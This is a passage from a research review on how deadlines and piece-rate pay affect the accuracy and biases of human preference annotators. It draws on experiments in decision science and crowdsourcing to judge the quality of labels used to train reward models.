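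Falling thresholds can also have the opposite effect, because unhurried people may stop early on close pairs too. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the fixed-threshold model predicts longer deliberation on close choices than researchers observe. If unhurried annotators do stop early on close pairs, their accuracy on those pairs is already below the figure in the table, and a deadline lowers it by less.

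### Do people spend too long on close choices?

If errors on close pairs matter little, people might do better to decide them faster. Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, argue that people spend too long on such choices. In their experiments, people kept spending too much time on low-stakes choices, even when the incentives favoured spending it on higher-stakes ones. When the researchers cut off decisions that took too long, participants used their time better, though the average gain was small. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, had already reported that a time limit could make people better off.

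The table shows why such a limit could help. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 5 improves accuracy by about the same amount at gaps of 0.1 and 0.4. But at 0.4, each avoided error is worth four times as much to the chooser and the extra deliberation takes less than half as long, so each extra second is worth nearly nine times as much. A person who uses the high threshold for both pairs spends most of their time on the closer pair, where extra time is worth less.

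Other economists doubt that long deliberation on close choices is irrational in itself. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The allocation of time in decision-making*, model a person whose estimates of value are noisy and improve with time. An optimal decision-maker of this kind spends less time on a choice when the options differ more in value. Participants made 27 choices between payments at different dates, and the model explained 54% of the variance in average decision time.

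*Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time* (Hausfeld and Resnjanskij, 2018) separates two effects of a smaller gap between the options. It makes the choice less important, which is a reason to spend less time on it, but it also makes the better option harder to identify, which can be a reason to spend more. Either effect can be larger, so taking longer over close choices does not show that someone is wasting time. Oud and colleagues have stronger evidence of wasted time, because their participants did better when someone else stopped them.

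Hausfeld and Resnjanskij also had 112 students choose between two lotteries, and randomly varied how much each second of thought cost. When time cost more, participants decided faster and made more choices that were inconsistent with their other choices, but their attitude to risk did not change significantly. A drift-diffusion model fitted to the data showed lower decision thresholds. In the raw data, slower choices contained more errors, because hard choices take longer. But when the researchers used the random differences in cost to isolate the effect of time, more time led to fewer errors.

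### When the error matters to someone else

A time limit that helps a person choose snacks may not help someone who collects those choices as labels. Economists measure an error by how much value the chooser loses, which is small when the options are close in value. A language model developer uses each choice as a record of which answer was better, and in standard training, mislabeling a close pair counts as much as mislabeling a clear one.

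The annotator's value gap can also be a poor measure of how much the difference between two answers matters. An annotator who will never take the medicine might be almost indifferent between two medical answers, even though one gives a slightly wrong dose. A wrong label can also have wider effects than a wrong snack choice, which disappoints one person once, because a reward model can apply what it learned from the label to many later answers. A later section covers how much a reward model learns from labels on close pairs.

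*Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* (Pirrone, Wen and Li, 2018) compared how people decide when an error costs them only the difference in value between the options and when it costs them the whole reward. Twenty-one students chose between two clouds of dots. In one session, they earned 1 yuan for every 1,000 dots in the clouds they chose, so choosing 30 dots over 35 cost them 0.005 yuan. In the other, they earned 0.04 or 0.08 yuan for each correct choice and nothing for a wrong one, so the same mistake cost 8 or 16 times as much. Each session consisted of timed blocks, so a slow choice left less time for others.

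Participants took about 0.2 seconds longer when the researchers paid them for being correct. The fitted threshold was also higher, and the drift varied less from trial to trial, which Pirrone and colleagues interpret as closer attention. Part of the difference may come from the one-second delay that followed each wrong answer in the session that paid for correct choices. The researchers added the delay because, without a time penalty for errors, participants in a timed block would earn the most by answering at random as fast as possible.

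People collecting labels generally want the care that participants showed when paid for being correct. A flat fee per item gives annotators less reason to be careful than either session did.

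## Do deadlines add noise or change what people prefer?

So far, we have assumed that time pressure lowers the decision threshold, so hurried annotators make more mistakes but still choose the better answer more often than not. A deadline might also change what people prefer, or lead them to use a simpler strategy, such as always picking the longer answer. Collecting more labels can average out random mistakes, but it won't remove a consistent bias toward longer answers.

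### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose many hurried annotators judge the close pair from the earlier example, where answer A is slightly better. If haste only lowers the threshold, each chooses A 62% of the time. But if haste also makes everyone lean towards B because it is longer, each might choose A only 45% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote would pick A in each case, assuming the annotators judge independently.

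| Annotators | Random errors only | Shared lean towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 45% |
| 3 | 68% | 43% |
| 25 | 89% | 31% |
| 101 | 99% | 16% |

Extra votes make the right result more likely if annotators' errors are random, but less likely if annotators share a lean toward the wrong answer. Reward models also pool many labels, and a later section covers how each kind of error affects them.

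Random errors can move one person's choices towards an even split but not past it. If the share choosing an option crosses 50% under a deadline, that therefore suggests a change in preference. *Stochastic representation decision theory* describes an experiment in which the share of people choosing low-risk gambles rose from below half to above half under time pressure.

But this test can mislead when it pools people with different preferences. Suppose 30% of annotators clearly prefer A, with a gap of 0.4, and 70% slightly prefer B, with a gap of 0.1. When they are careful, A receives 48% of the votes. If everyone's threshold halves, A receives 53%, although nobody's preferences have changed. To distinguish noise from a change in preference, researchers need many choices from each person and a model that estimates the two separately.

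### Separating the three effects

In the first experiment of *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking* (Olschewski and Rieskamp, 2021), 43 current and former students in Basel chose between pairs of gambles and received the outcome of one randomly selected choice. They saw the same 120 pairs twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with 2 seconds. They picked the riskier gamble in 36% of choices with the 30-second limit and 40% with the 2-second limit. Time pressure might have made them more willing to take risks, but random errors would also have moved the figure towards 50%.

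The researchers assumed that a gamble's value to a person, U, depends on its average payout and on how widely the payouts vary:

U = expected value + β × standard deviation

P(Y preferred to X) = Φ((U_Y − U_X) / θ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. β measures the person's taste for risk and is negative for someone who dislikes risk. θ measures noise, so a higher θ means less consistent choices.

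Time pressure had no clear effect on β (estimate 0.01, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.09), but noise roughly doubled, with θ rising from 0.15 to 0.32. At these values, someone who picks a gamble 90% of the time when unhurried would pick it 73% of the time under pressure.

The model also allowed for three simple strategies that compare one outcome at a time. In the most common one, participants first compared the worst outcome of each gamble and, if one was noticeably better, picked that gamble and ignored the other outcomes. The estimated probability that a participant used a simple strategy rose from 4% to 23% under time pressure. But choices also became less consistent among participants who still weighed all the information.

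The second experiment had 60 participants, more complex gambles and time limits that averaged about 4 seconds and were based on each person's pace. Again, noise increased and taste for risk did not clearly change. Use of simple strategies rose from 21% to 38%, although the interval for this increase just included zero. In some pairs, one gamble was better whatever the person's attitude to risk, so the researchers could count outright mistakes. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, participants chose it 3.3% of the time without time pressure and 9.7% with it. When the worse gamble was the safer one, the figures were 16.8% and 22.5%.

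This is good evidence that tight limits mainly added noise to these choices. The evidence on strategies is weaker, because the researchers included only three and assumed that each participant used the same one throughout a condition. Any other shortcut participants took could have looked like noise.

Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) found clearer signs of a shortcut in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, an experiment in which 99 paid Mechanical Turk workers chose repeatedly among four options and learned from the payouts which were best. With a limit of 400 milliseconds, the odds of repeating the previous choice were 40% higher, and the size of the last payout had less influence on whether workers repeated it. Their choices also became less varied overall, whereas purely random errors would have made them more varied.

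A hurried annotator could develop a similar habit, such as always clicking on the left-hand answer. If the software randomises the order of the answers, this habit produces random errors that average out. Errors from a habit of picking the longer answer would not average out, because the same answer is longer for every annotator.

### Hurrying compared with waiting

A larger set of experiments seems at first to show that haste also changes preferences. For *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017) recruited about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. Participants chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering.

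Hurried participants gambled less often than those who had to wait when choosing between possible gains (61% of the time, compared with 67%), and more often when choosing between losses (53%, compared with 46%). Hurried choices were noisier, but the groups' attitudes to risk still differed after the researchers accounted for this.

However, these figures compare hurrying with forced waiting, and most unhurried annotators can answer whenever they like. The last experiment included a third group with no time constraint, and each group had 202 people. For losses, the hurried group gambled 45.3% of the time, the unconstrained group 45.4%, and the group that had to wait 39.5%. Waiting, rather than the deadline, therefore seems to have changed people's choices about losses. The results for choices about gains were inconclusive. Compared with no time constraint, the deadline clearly increased noise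 for gains, but the increase for losses was not significant at the 5% level (p = .08).

### People who miss the deadline

Deadlines can also change the results by removing people from the data. In the experiments by Kirchler and colleagues, hurried participants missed only 2.5% to 6.2% of choices, so this probably had little effect. The effect can be larger with stricter limits.

*Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (Kocher, Schindler and colleagues, 2018) studied the people who ran out of time. In Munich, 379 participants made 24 risky choices under time pressure and another 24 with ample time. The time limit applied to each set of 12 choices, as a limit on Mechanical Turk can apply to a whole batch of comparisons. Ninety participants left at least one set unfinished.

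With ample time, these 90 had made better choices than those who met the limits, with an average expected loss of €1.06 compared with €1.21. They had also taken longer (324 seconds compared with 221). Under pressure, they still chose better on the early items, but they spent so long on them that they ran out of time later.

If researchers excluded these participants, the remaining group would be worse at the task even without a deadline. Comparing that group with everyone who worked without a deadline would make the deadline look more harmful than it was. Kocher and colleagues cite a similar argument about research on time pressure and cooperation, where attempts to repeat a well-known result may have failed because the original studies excluded about half of their participants for missing the time limit.

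The same could happen in preference annotation. If a platform discards unfinished work, a strict limit could remove labels from some of the most careful annotators. If the limit applies to each pair separately, close pairs would be the most likely to go missing, because they take the longest.

### What people notice first

A deadline can consistently bias someone's choices, even if their preferences stay the same, when some information takes longer to influence the decision. *Healthful choices depend on the latency and rate of information accumulation* (Sullivan and Huettel, 2021) adds this idea to the drift-diffusion model by giving each attribute its own weight and its own starting time, before which it adds nothing to the drift.

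They fitted the model to the choices of 79 people deciding between foods. On average, taste began to influence the decision after about 0.4 seconds and healthiness after about 0.9 seconds. Taste also had a much larger weight, so its earlier start was only one reason people chose tasty foods. The model fitted better than one in which both attributes started at the same time.

An example with two written answers shows how a deadline could matter. Answer B has a clearer layout, which moves the evidence towards B by 0.3 per second from the start. After 10 seconds, the annotator notices a factual error in B, which moves the evidence towards A by 0.5 per second. Ignoring noise, the evidence favours B by 3 at that point, then moves towards A at a net 0.2 per second.

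The hasty annotator, with a threshold of 2.5, chooses B after about 8 seconds and never notices the error. The careful annotator, with a threshold of 5, chooses A after 50 seconds. A deadline under 25 seconds could make even the careful annotator choose B, because B is ahead until then. Both annotators care equally about errors and layout. Other annotators who notice things in the same order would make the same mistake, so a majority vote wouldn't correct it.

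*Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The first experiment used the mouse movements of 126 students to estimate whether each person considered the amounts or the dates first. Most considered the amounts first. A 2-second limit raised the share of choices for the larger, later payment from 59% to 66%, whereas random errors would normally have moved it towards 50%.

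The deadline made students more patient if they considered the amounts first and less patient if they considered the dates first. A deadline therefore produces a shared error only to the extent that people consider information in the same order.

In four further experiments, the researchers showed either the amounts or the dates first, with a gap of 1.5 or 3 seconds before the rest appeared. Participants made patient choices 9 to 12 percentage points more often when they saw the amounts first. The effect appeared both in the two experiments where participants could answer before seeing everything and in the two where they could not, so early answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

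This is strong evidence that the order of information affects choices, but weaker evidence that timing explains the effect of deadlines. In the first experiment, the model with separate starting times didn't predict new choices significantly better than a standard drift-diffusion model. Chen and colleagues point out that leaning towards one option before seeing the details can produce behaviour very similar to that produced by separate starting times.

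Time pressure can also weaken some biases. People's preference between two options can change when a third is added, and *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* cites several studies in which this effect became weaker under time pressure. One explanation is that people need time to compare all three options.

### Would hurried annotators favour the more polished answer?

Annotators can see an answer's length and layout almost immediately, and its tone within a few sentences. They may have to read to the end or look something up to find a factual error. If timing matters for text as it does for payments, a deadline should lead annotators to give too much weight to length, layout and tone. This is an inference, because none of the experiments above varied how long people had to compare two texts.

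Some evidence about text is consistent with the idea that hurried raters rely more on what they can judge quickly. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters generally took longer to judge the quality of the information in AI answers than to judge its presentation. This support is weak, though, because raters judged accuracy faster than the other informational qualities. The questionnaire also asked about presentation first, so the times don't show what raters would have noticed first on their own. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), people comparing two AI answers in Indian languages slightly preferred the longer one, and this preference grew with the difference in length up to about 100 words. The researchers did not vary the time allowed, so the preference may be unrelated to haste.

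*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time participants had. Those with enough time were better at judging relevance, trustworthiness and stance than those with too little. However, participants were not choosing between two answers, and the lower scores could come from random errors or a shared bias.

Studies of shopping provide a rough parallel. In *The effect of time pressure on the choice between brands*, Nowlis found that people under time pressure more often chose higher-quality brands over lower-quality ones, and models with extra features over basic ones. Well-known brands and long lists of features are easy to notice, and so are long, neatly formatted answers.

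A direct test would use pairs in which the more polished answer contains an error that careful annotators usually catch. Each annotator would judge many such pairs, some with a deadline and some without. If the deadline only added random errors, an annotator who usually chose the correct answer would choose it closer to half the time. If the deadline made the annotator rely mainly on early impressions, they would choose it less than half the time.

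### Do hurried people avoid difficult choices?

In the five studies in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* (Dhar and Nowlis, 1999), shoppers could choose a product or defer the decision. Time pressure made them less likely to defer when the choice was difficult, but not when it was easy. Dhar and Nowlis attribute this to hurried people using simpler rules that ignore some of the tradeoffs, which makes the decision feel less difficult.

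*A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* notes that in other studies, time pressure instead increased deferral. Results may differ partly because the consequences of deferring differ. A shopper can come back another day, while an annotator who skips a pair may lose the fee for it, or may save time by moving on to an easier one.

If Dhar and Nowlis's finding applies to annotation, hurried annotators would mark fewer close pairs as ties, where the interface allows ties, and would instead choose an answer based on one or two noticeable features. Their labels would look more decisive even though they had considered less.

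## Does payment per item make people rush?

Unlike a deadline, a piece rate lets annotators take longer on a pair, but doing so lowers their hourly earnings. In experiments, workers paid per item have usually been faster than workers paid for their time, by 6% in one case and 38% in another, but not always less accurate. A simple earnings model shows how much an annotator could gain by hurrying, which helps in judging how strongly real workers respond to that incentive.

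### What haste is worth

Suppose an annotator receives a fixed fee for each pair and there is always another pair to judge. They spend R seconds reading and then some time deciding. If each wrong choice costs them x dollars on average, their hourly wage is:

Hourly wage = 3600 × (fee − x × error rate) / (R + mean decision time)

This calculation uses the $0.25 fee from *AlpacaFarm* and assumes a reading time of 30 seconds and no penalty for errors. On the close pair from the earlier example, the careful annotator deliberates for 23 seconds and earns about $17 an hour, while the hasty one deliberates for 6 seconds and earns about $25. Halving the threshold raises the wage by 47% and lowers accuracy from 73% to 62%.

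With a large enough penalty, the careful threshold (5) pays better than the hasty one (2.5). The last column of the table gives the value of x above which this happens, if all the pairs have the same value gap.

| Value gap | Careful wage, no penalty | Hasty wage, no penalty | Penalty needed per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16.36 | $24.83 | none is enough |
| 0.05 | $16.52 | $24.85 | $0.45 |
| 0.1 | $16.95 | $24.91 | $0.41 |
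| 0.2 | $18.35 | $25.16 | $0.37 |
| 0.4 | $21.40 | $25.89 | $0.42 |

On the close pair, each error must cost the annotator more than $0.41, well above the fee for the pair. Because x is an average over all errors, caught or not, the deduction for each caught error must be more than $4.10 if a checker catches only one in ten.

The penalty needed to make deliberation pay is lowest at a gap of 0.2, where deliberation improves accuracy the most. It rises towards $0.50 as the gap shrinks, because deliberation then prevents fewer errors. On an exact tie, no penalty is large enough, because deliberation prevents no errors and only reduces the number of pairs the annotator finishes.

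Annotators can choose thresholds other than these two. With a penalty of $0.41, a threshold of about 3.6 pays best on the close pair, and the penalty would have to reach about $0.49 before a threshold of 5 paid best. Annotators could also skip the reading and click at random every two seconds, which would earn them $450 an hour with no penalty and $81 an hour with a penalty of $0.41. Random clicking stops being profitable only when the penalty is at least twice the fee.

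Annotators also don't know in advance which pairs are close, so they can't save a high threshold for the pairs where it is worthwhile. If half the pairs have a gap of 0.1 and half have a gap of 0.5, and the annotator uses one threshold for all of them, the penalty needed is about $0.50.

On long answers, a piece rate mainly rewards skimming rather than deciding quickly. When a pair takes four minutes to read, halving the threshold on the close pair raises the wage by only 7%, because deliberation is a small part of the total time. Reading for two minutes instead of four raises it by 84%.

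### Do people maximise their earnings per minute?

The calculation shows what would pay best, but people may not behave that way. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?* (2010), with 80 adults recruited around Princeton University. Twenty judged whether moving dots were drifting left or right, and the other 60 judged whether asterisks filled more or less than half of a grid. Each correct choice earned 1 cent, and the highest earner in each group of 20 won $100. Participants worked in blocks of four or seven minutes, so choosing slowly left them fewer chances to earn.

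Under this scheme, a very low threshold leads to too many errors and a very high one to too few choices. Participants earn the most per minute at a single threshold in between. On average, they set their thresholds higher than this, so they were slower and more accurate than they would have been if they only wanted money. The top 30% of earners came very close to the best tradeoff. Some of the lowest earners took about ten times as long to decide as other participants.

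Bogacz and colleagues suggest that people may be too careful because they care about being right as well as about earning money. The middle 60% of earners behaved roughly as if each error cost them half a cent on top of the cent they failed to earn. Bogacz and colleagues add that extra caution may be sensible when people are unsure of the best threshold, because setting it too low reduces earnings more than setting it too high by the same amount.

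This is some reason to expect annotators to be more careful than the earnings model implies, but participants in the experiment had stronger reasons to be accurate than annotators paid per item do. They earned nothing for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to setting x equal to the fee in the formula. They also heard a beep after each correct choice, whereas preference annotators seldom learn whether they were right.

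Annotators who wanted to maximise their earnings would still rush even if they were paid only for correct answers. With a $0.25 fee and 30 seconds of reading, the best threshold for the close pair would be about 1.4, so the annotator would deliberate for 2 seconds and be right 57% of the time. If each error also cost them half the fee, as it seemed to for the middle group at Princeton, x would be about $0.37, still less than the $0.41 needed for the careful threshold to pay better than the hasty one.

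In the first group to do the asterisk task, a few participants tried to earn money quickly by holding down one button throughout a block, which gave them instant answers and an error rate close to 50%. The researchers then changed the software so that people had to release the buttons before each new trial.

The experiment also varied the delay between choices from half a second to two seconds. With longer delays, participants made fewer errors and took longer to decide, as the theory predicts. When each choice involves a long wait, a little more thought adds proportionally less to the total time. Longer reading times should have a similar effect in annotation, provided that accuracy is rewarded and the annotator actually reads.

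### When each second has a price

Researchers can also study this by charging people for their time, as Hausfeld and Resnjanskij did in the lottery experiment described earlier. Each choice came with a "time account" of €3, which shrank by 0, 10, 30 or 100 cents a second, depending on the group. The average decision took 3.05 seconds when time was free, 1.77 seconds at 10 cents, 1.70 at 30 cents and 1.30 at 100 cents. Introducing a small charge therefore shortened decisions much more than tripling it did. For a pair of lotteries with a typical difference in value, the estimated chance of picking the worse one rose from 24% when time was free to 35% at the highest charge.

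People may still deliberate for too long when they don't know how much is at stake. *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs* reports two experiments in which participants chose between lotteries, sometimes knowing in advance how much the lotteries differed in value. Participants responded to the cost of time, but when they didn't know the difference, they took too long to decide. If annotators do the same, they may spend longer on close pairs than a piece rate makes worthwhile, which would reduce their pay but improve their labels.

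Dzionara and Witzig used a visual search task more demanding than judging lotteries or dots, which takes seconds. The reward for a correct solution fell as time passed, and participants either fixed their time in advance or decided when to stop while working. In both cases, the cost of time and the participant's own ability predicted how long they took. Confidence and attitudes to uncertainty predicted this only when participants fixed their time in advance. An annotator's estimate of how long a project will take may therefore poorly predict how long they spend on it.

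### Payment by the item, the mark or the minute

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) provides the most informative comparison of pay schemes. It used a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets by examining graphs of a star's brightness. A planet passing in front of the star causes a small dip, called a transit. The researchers used 250 graphs with simulated transits, so they knew the right answers, and 750 without any. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around the dips they saw and could stop whenever they liked.

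The researchers randomly assigned workers to receive a fixed amount per graph, per box drawn or per minute. Accuracy did not affect pay under any scheme. To prevent obvious abuse, the software required at least five seconds per graph, allowed no more than eight boxes, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity.

In a pilot, the researchers set the rates so that workers who behaved like the volunteers would earn $4.80 an hour under every scheme. But paid workers were much faster than the volunteers, so those paid per graph earned $8.06 an hour and those paid per box earned $10.99 an hour. For the main experiment, with 356 new workers, the researchers cut the piece rates to bring hourly earnings closer together. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the payment scheme from the effect of the amount paid.

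| | Per graph ($0.0331) | Per box ($0.0197) | Per minute ($0.08) | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per graph | 21 | 28 | 35 | 50 |
| Boxes per graph | 1.38 | 1.90 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Share of transits found | 45.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 51.8% |
| Share of boxes that were correct | 66.0% | 63.5% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 | $4.80 | none |

Workers paid per graph spent 38% less time on each one than workers paid per minute. They also found fewer of the transits, and more of their boxes were wrong. The volunteers' time is not strictly comparable, because their version of the task could include extra questions.

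Workers paid per box, by contrast, drew about 40% more boxes than the others and had the lowest share of correct ones. The researchers suggest that someone paid this way might "see" more transits without being dishonest, since many dips are ambiguous. Preference annotators also interpret ambiguous evidence, so their pay could influence their judgments even if they don't consciously decide to be less careful.

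In the study by Mao and colleagues, payment by the minute had its clearest advantage on the easy graphs, where workers paid that way found by far the most transits. On the hardest graphs, workers paid per graph found by far the smallest share of transits, but the reported significance test compares them with volunteers and workers paid per box, not with workers paid by the minute. The results therefore don't show that switching from hourly pay to a piece rate does the most harm on hard items.

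The size of the speed difference is also uncertain. In the pilot, workers paid per graph took 25 seconds and those paid per minute took 27, a gap of only 9%. In the main experiment, workers paid per minute took 35 seconds, even though the rate per minute was the same. The pilot attracted a rush of workers who had heard on forums that the task paid well, and they may have worked differently from those who came later.

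Slower work also cost more. At the average speeds, a graph cost 3.3 cents when workers were paid per graph and about 4.6 cents when they were paid per minute. Workers paid per minute were inactive 15% of the time, compared with 10% for those paid per graph, so they did not spend all of the extra time looking for planets.

A worker searching a graph can overlook a transit entirely, so the task is more like finding a factual error in a long answer than like weighing two answers whose merits are already clear. The experiment is therefore better evidence that piece rates make workers inspect less thoroughly than that piece rates lower their decision threshold.

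### A piece rate that did no harm

Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues (2019), in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, found no loss of quality in a much larger experiment. They recruited about 2,700 workers on Mechanical Turk to copy fragments of an old Latin text for ten minutes. The fragments were pictures of historic type with some hard-to-read letters, so careless workers could easily make mistakes. Everyone received $2, and some also received 1 cent or 5 cents for each fragment they submitted.

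Workers without a piece rate completed 22.2 fragments on average. Either piece rate raised this by about 1.4 fragments, or 6%. Errors stayed at about 1.8% of the text in all groups. The researchers had expected workers on a piece rate to type faster and make more mistakes, since they earned it whether or not the text was correct.

Fest and colleagues also tested whether workers were careful only because they suspected that the researchers would check their work and refuse to pay for mistakes. They recruited 400 more workers and promised to pay the bonus without looking for typing errors and to approve everyone automatically. Quality still didn't fall. The researchers conclude that online workers seem to take some pride in doing a decent job.

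In both the original experiment and this follow-up, workers who typed more fragments also made slightly fewer errors, but this could be because skilled typists are both faster and more accurate. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence that speed is harmless in this task.

The piece rates may have done no harm because they barely changed how fast people worked. The time per fragment fell from about 27 seconds to 25. Workers were guaranteed $2, and the 1-cent rate added only about 24 cents. The 5-cent rate added about $1.18 but didn't make them any faster than the 1-cent rate did. They may have had little room to speed up because they had to type every letter, whereas a preference annotator can read as little as they like and then choose an answer with one click.

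### Higher pay or a different kind of pay

In the earnings model, raising the piece rate doesn't remove the incentive to rush. Doubling the fee to $0.50 doubles both hourly wages on the close pair, to about $34 for careful work and $50 for hasty work, so rushing still pays 47% more. The penalty needed to make care worthwhile also doubles, to $0.82. A higher fee could help indirectly by making annotators more afraid of losing the work.

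In most experiments, higher rates increase the amount of work people do but not its quality. Mason and Watts (2009) offered Mechanical Turk workers different amounts per task, including for sorting sets of pictures. Workers did more tasks when the rate was higher, but the quality didn't improve. According to Horton and Chilton's *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010), Mason and Watts thought that higher pay had changed what workers believed about the job. If workers who earn more also think the work is worth more, the higher rate gives them no additional reason to try harder.

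This may be why a change in pay can affect quality even when the level of pay doesn't. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) in which pay depended on performance. Workers on high and low rates did equally good work, but raising the rate during a session improved quality and lowering it reduced quality. Annotators whose fee is cut halfway through a project might therefore become less careful than annotators who had the lower fee from the start.

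Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate, which paid workers for each task, with a quota, which paid them only after they finished a whole bundle of tasks. Workers put in more effort and completed more tasks under the quota. Unlike an hourly target, this quota set no time limit, but workers still had an incentive to hurry because finishing the bundle faster got them the money sooner. The earnings model therefore can't explain the result, and workers must have been responding to something other than their wage per minute.

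### Do workers think in hourly wages?

Horton and Chilton separately tested how workers respond to pay and to time. Workers on Mechanical Turk clicked back and forth between two bars on a screen in blocks of ten clicks, and could quit after any block. Each block paid less than the one before, so that the first ten blocks earned half of the maximum and the next ten earned half of what remained. A worker who weighed money against time would stop once the next block paid too little for the time it would take.

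In one experiment, 92 workers had bars either close together or far apart. A block took about 6 seconds in the easy version and 11 in the hard one, so the hard version paid little more than half as much per minute. Both groups still completed about 20 blocks on average. In the other experiment, 198 workers could earn up to either 10 or 30 cents. Pay did matter here, as 42% of workers on the low rate stopped before completing ten blocks, compared with 27% on the high rate.

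Workers therefore responded to the amount they were offered but not noticeably to the time it took to earn. The estimates are imprecise, and a difference of five seconds may have been too small for people to care about. If annotators think the same way, they may consider the fee per pair rather than their hourly wage, and the 47% gain from rushing would influence them less than the model suggests.

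Some workers also seemed to aim for a particular total. Among those who could earn up to 30 cents, 33 of 99 stopped at a multiple of five cents, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Horton and Chilton call such people target earners. An annotator who wants to make $20 in an evening has a reason to hurry under a piece rate, because working faster gets them to $20 sooner, which it wouldn't under hourly pay.

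Expectations about time can have a similar effect. In a laboratory experiment described in a thesis, Bhui gave participants information about how long a task would take. Once they passed the time they expected, they sped up, even though this made their work worse and lost them money. An annotator who has read that a comparison should take a minute might therefore start to hurry after 60 seconds, most likely on close pairs and long texts.

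### Why the results conflict

Outside crowdsourcing, too, piece rates have sometimes raised output without an obvious loss of quality and sometimes damaged quality. Mao and colleagues cite Lazear's study of Safelite, an American windscreen-fitting company. Productivity rose by 44% when Safelite replaced hourly wages with piece rates, but the company also had a policy that discouraged poor work. A field study of Chinese factory workers by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), cited by Fest and colleagues, strongly supported the theory that people neglect quality when an employer pays only for quantity. Hong and colleagues argue that their result differed from many others because the employer truly could not observe quality, so workers had no reputation to protect.

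Uncertainty about monitoring can also make people careful. Al-Ubaydli and others (2015), cited by Fest and colleagues, propose that workers who don't know how closely an employer is watching may do better work under a piece rate than under a fixed wage. Workers on Mechanical Turk have good reason to worry about being checked, because the person who posts a task can reject the result. The worker then loses the fee and has their approval rating lowered, and many tasks are open only to workers with a high rating. When Mao and colleagues asked people why they had stopped looking for planets, many said they were unsure of the quality of their work. Some feared rejection, while others didn't want to submit bad data.

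In the earnings model, fear of rejection works like a larger x, because one rejected batch can cost a worker far more than the fee for a single item. But it can't explain why the Latin typists stayed accurate after learning that nobody would check their work. Habit is a plausible reason. They had all completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more, so they had already learned to work carefully and may not have changed their routine for a ten-minute job. They may also have doubted that their work would really go unchecked.

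How easily workers can see their own mistakes probably matters too. Someone copying text can compare each letter with the picture, and will notice a wrong one if they take pride in their work. But someone searching for planets doesn't know when they have overlooked a faint transit, so they can stop early and still believe they did the job properly. This could explain why quality fell in the planet search but not in the typing task, although the planet searchers also sped up much more.

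None of these experiments asked people to compare two items, but preference annotation has more in common with the search for planets. When two answers are close in quality, neither the annotator nor the employer can easily tell that a choice was wrong, and an annotator who skims won't know what they missed. Fear of rejection should still keep most annotators from clicking at random, because gold questions and absurd choices would expose them. It gives them much less reason to spend another 20 seconds on two decent answers. An annotator paid per item can therefore rush through close pairs without hurting their record or feeling guilty.

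## What have time limits done to crowdsourced labels?

Researchers have given people between a tenth of a second and a minute to label each document, image or short text. The longer limits have done little measurable harm, and one team reported that limits improved the labels. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, faster decisions were less accurate. How long people take without a limit explains much of this apparent conflict.

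### Limits on judging documents

Developers testing a search engine need to know which documents are relevant to a given search. For *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues paid workers on the platform CrowdFlower to judge relevance and varied how much time they had. They concluded that time limits improved the judgments and that 25 to 30 seconds per document worked best. The full results, in Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, support a weaker conclusion.

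The first of four experiments had no time limit. Workers in the United States and India rated news articles on a four-level scale from not relevant to highly relevant. The median judgment took 13 seconds, and about three quarters took less than 27. To measure quality, the researchers compared the majority vote of five workers with earlier ratings by trained students. Agreement (kappa) was 0.50 for American workers and 0.47 for Indian workers.

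In another experiment, the same articles disappeared after 15 or 30 seconds, and workers could answer before or after that. Average kappa across the two countries was 0.50 with the 15-second limit and 0.48 with the 30-second one, almost the same as with no limit. In a test of shorter limits on other articles, American workers reached 0.52 with 15 seconds, 0.51 with 7 and 0.39 with 3, which suggested that 3 seconds was too little.

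The figure of 25 to 30 seconds comes from the last experiment, in which workers saw each document for a fixed time and could not answer sooner. The researchers collected fewer judgments per document when the display time was longer, to keep the total working time for each document at about 150 seconds.

| Seconds shown | Judgments per document | Kappa, United States | Kappa, India |
|---|---|---|---|
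| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The figures rise and fall so irregularly that the exact position of the peak means little. A fixed display also forces people to wait, and since most untimed judgments took well under 30 seconds, a 30-second display would have slowed most workers down. If the rise from 0.50 to 0.61 among American workers is real, it is better evidence for making people look longer than for hurrying them.

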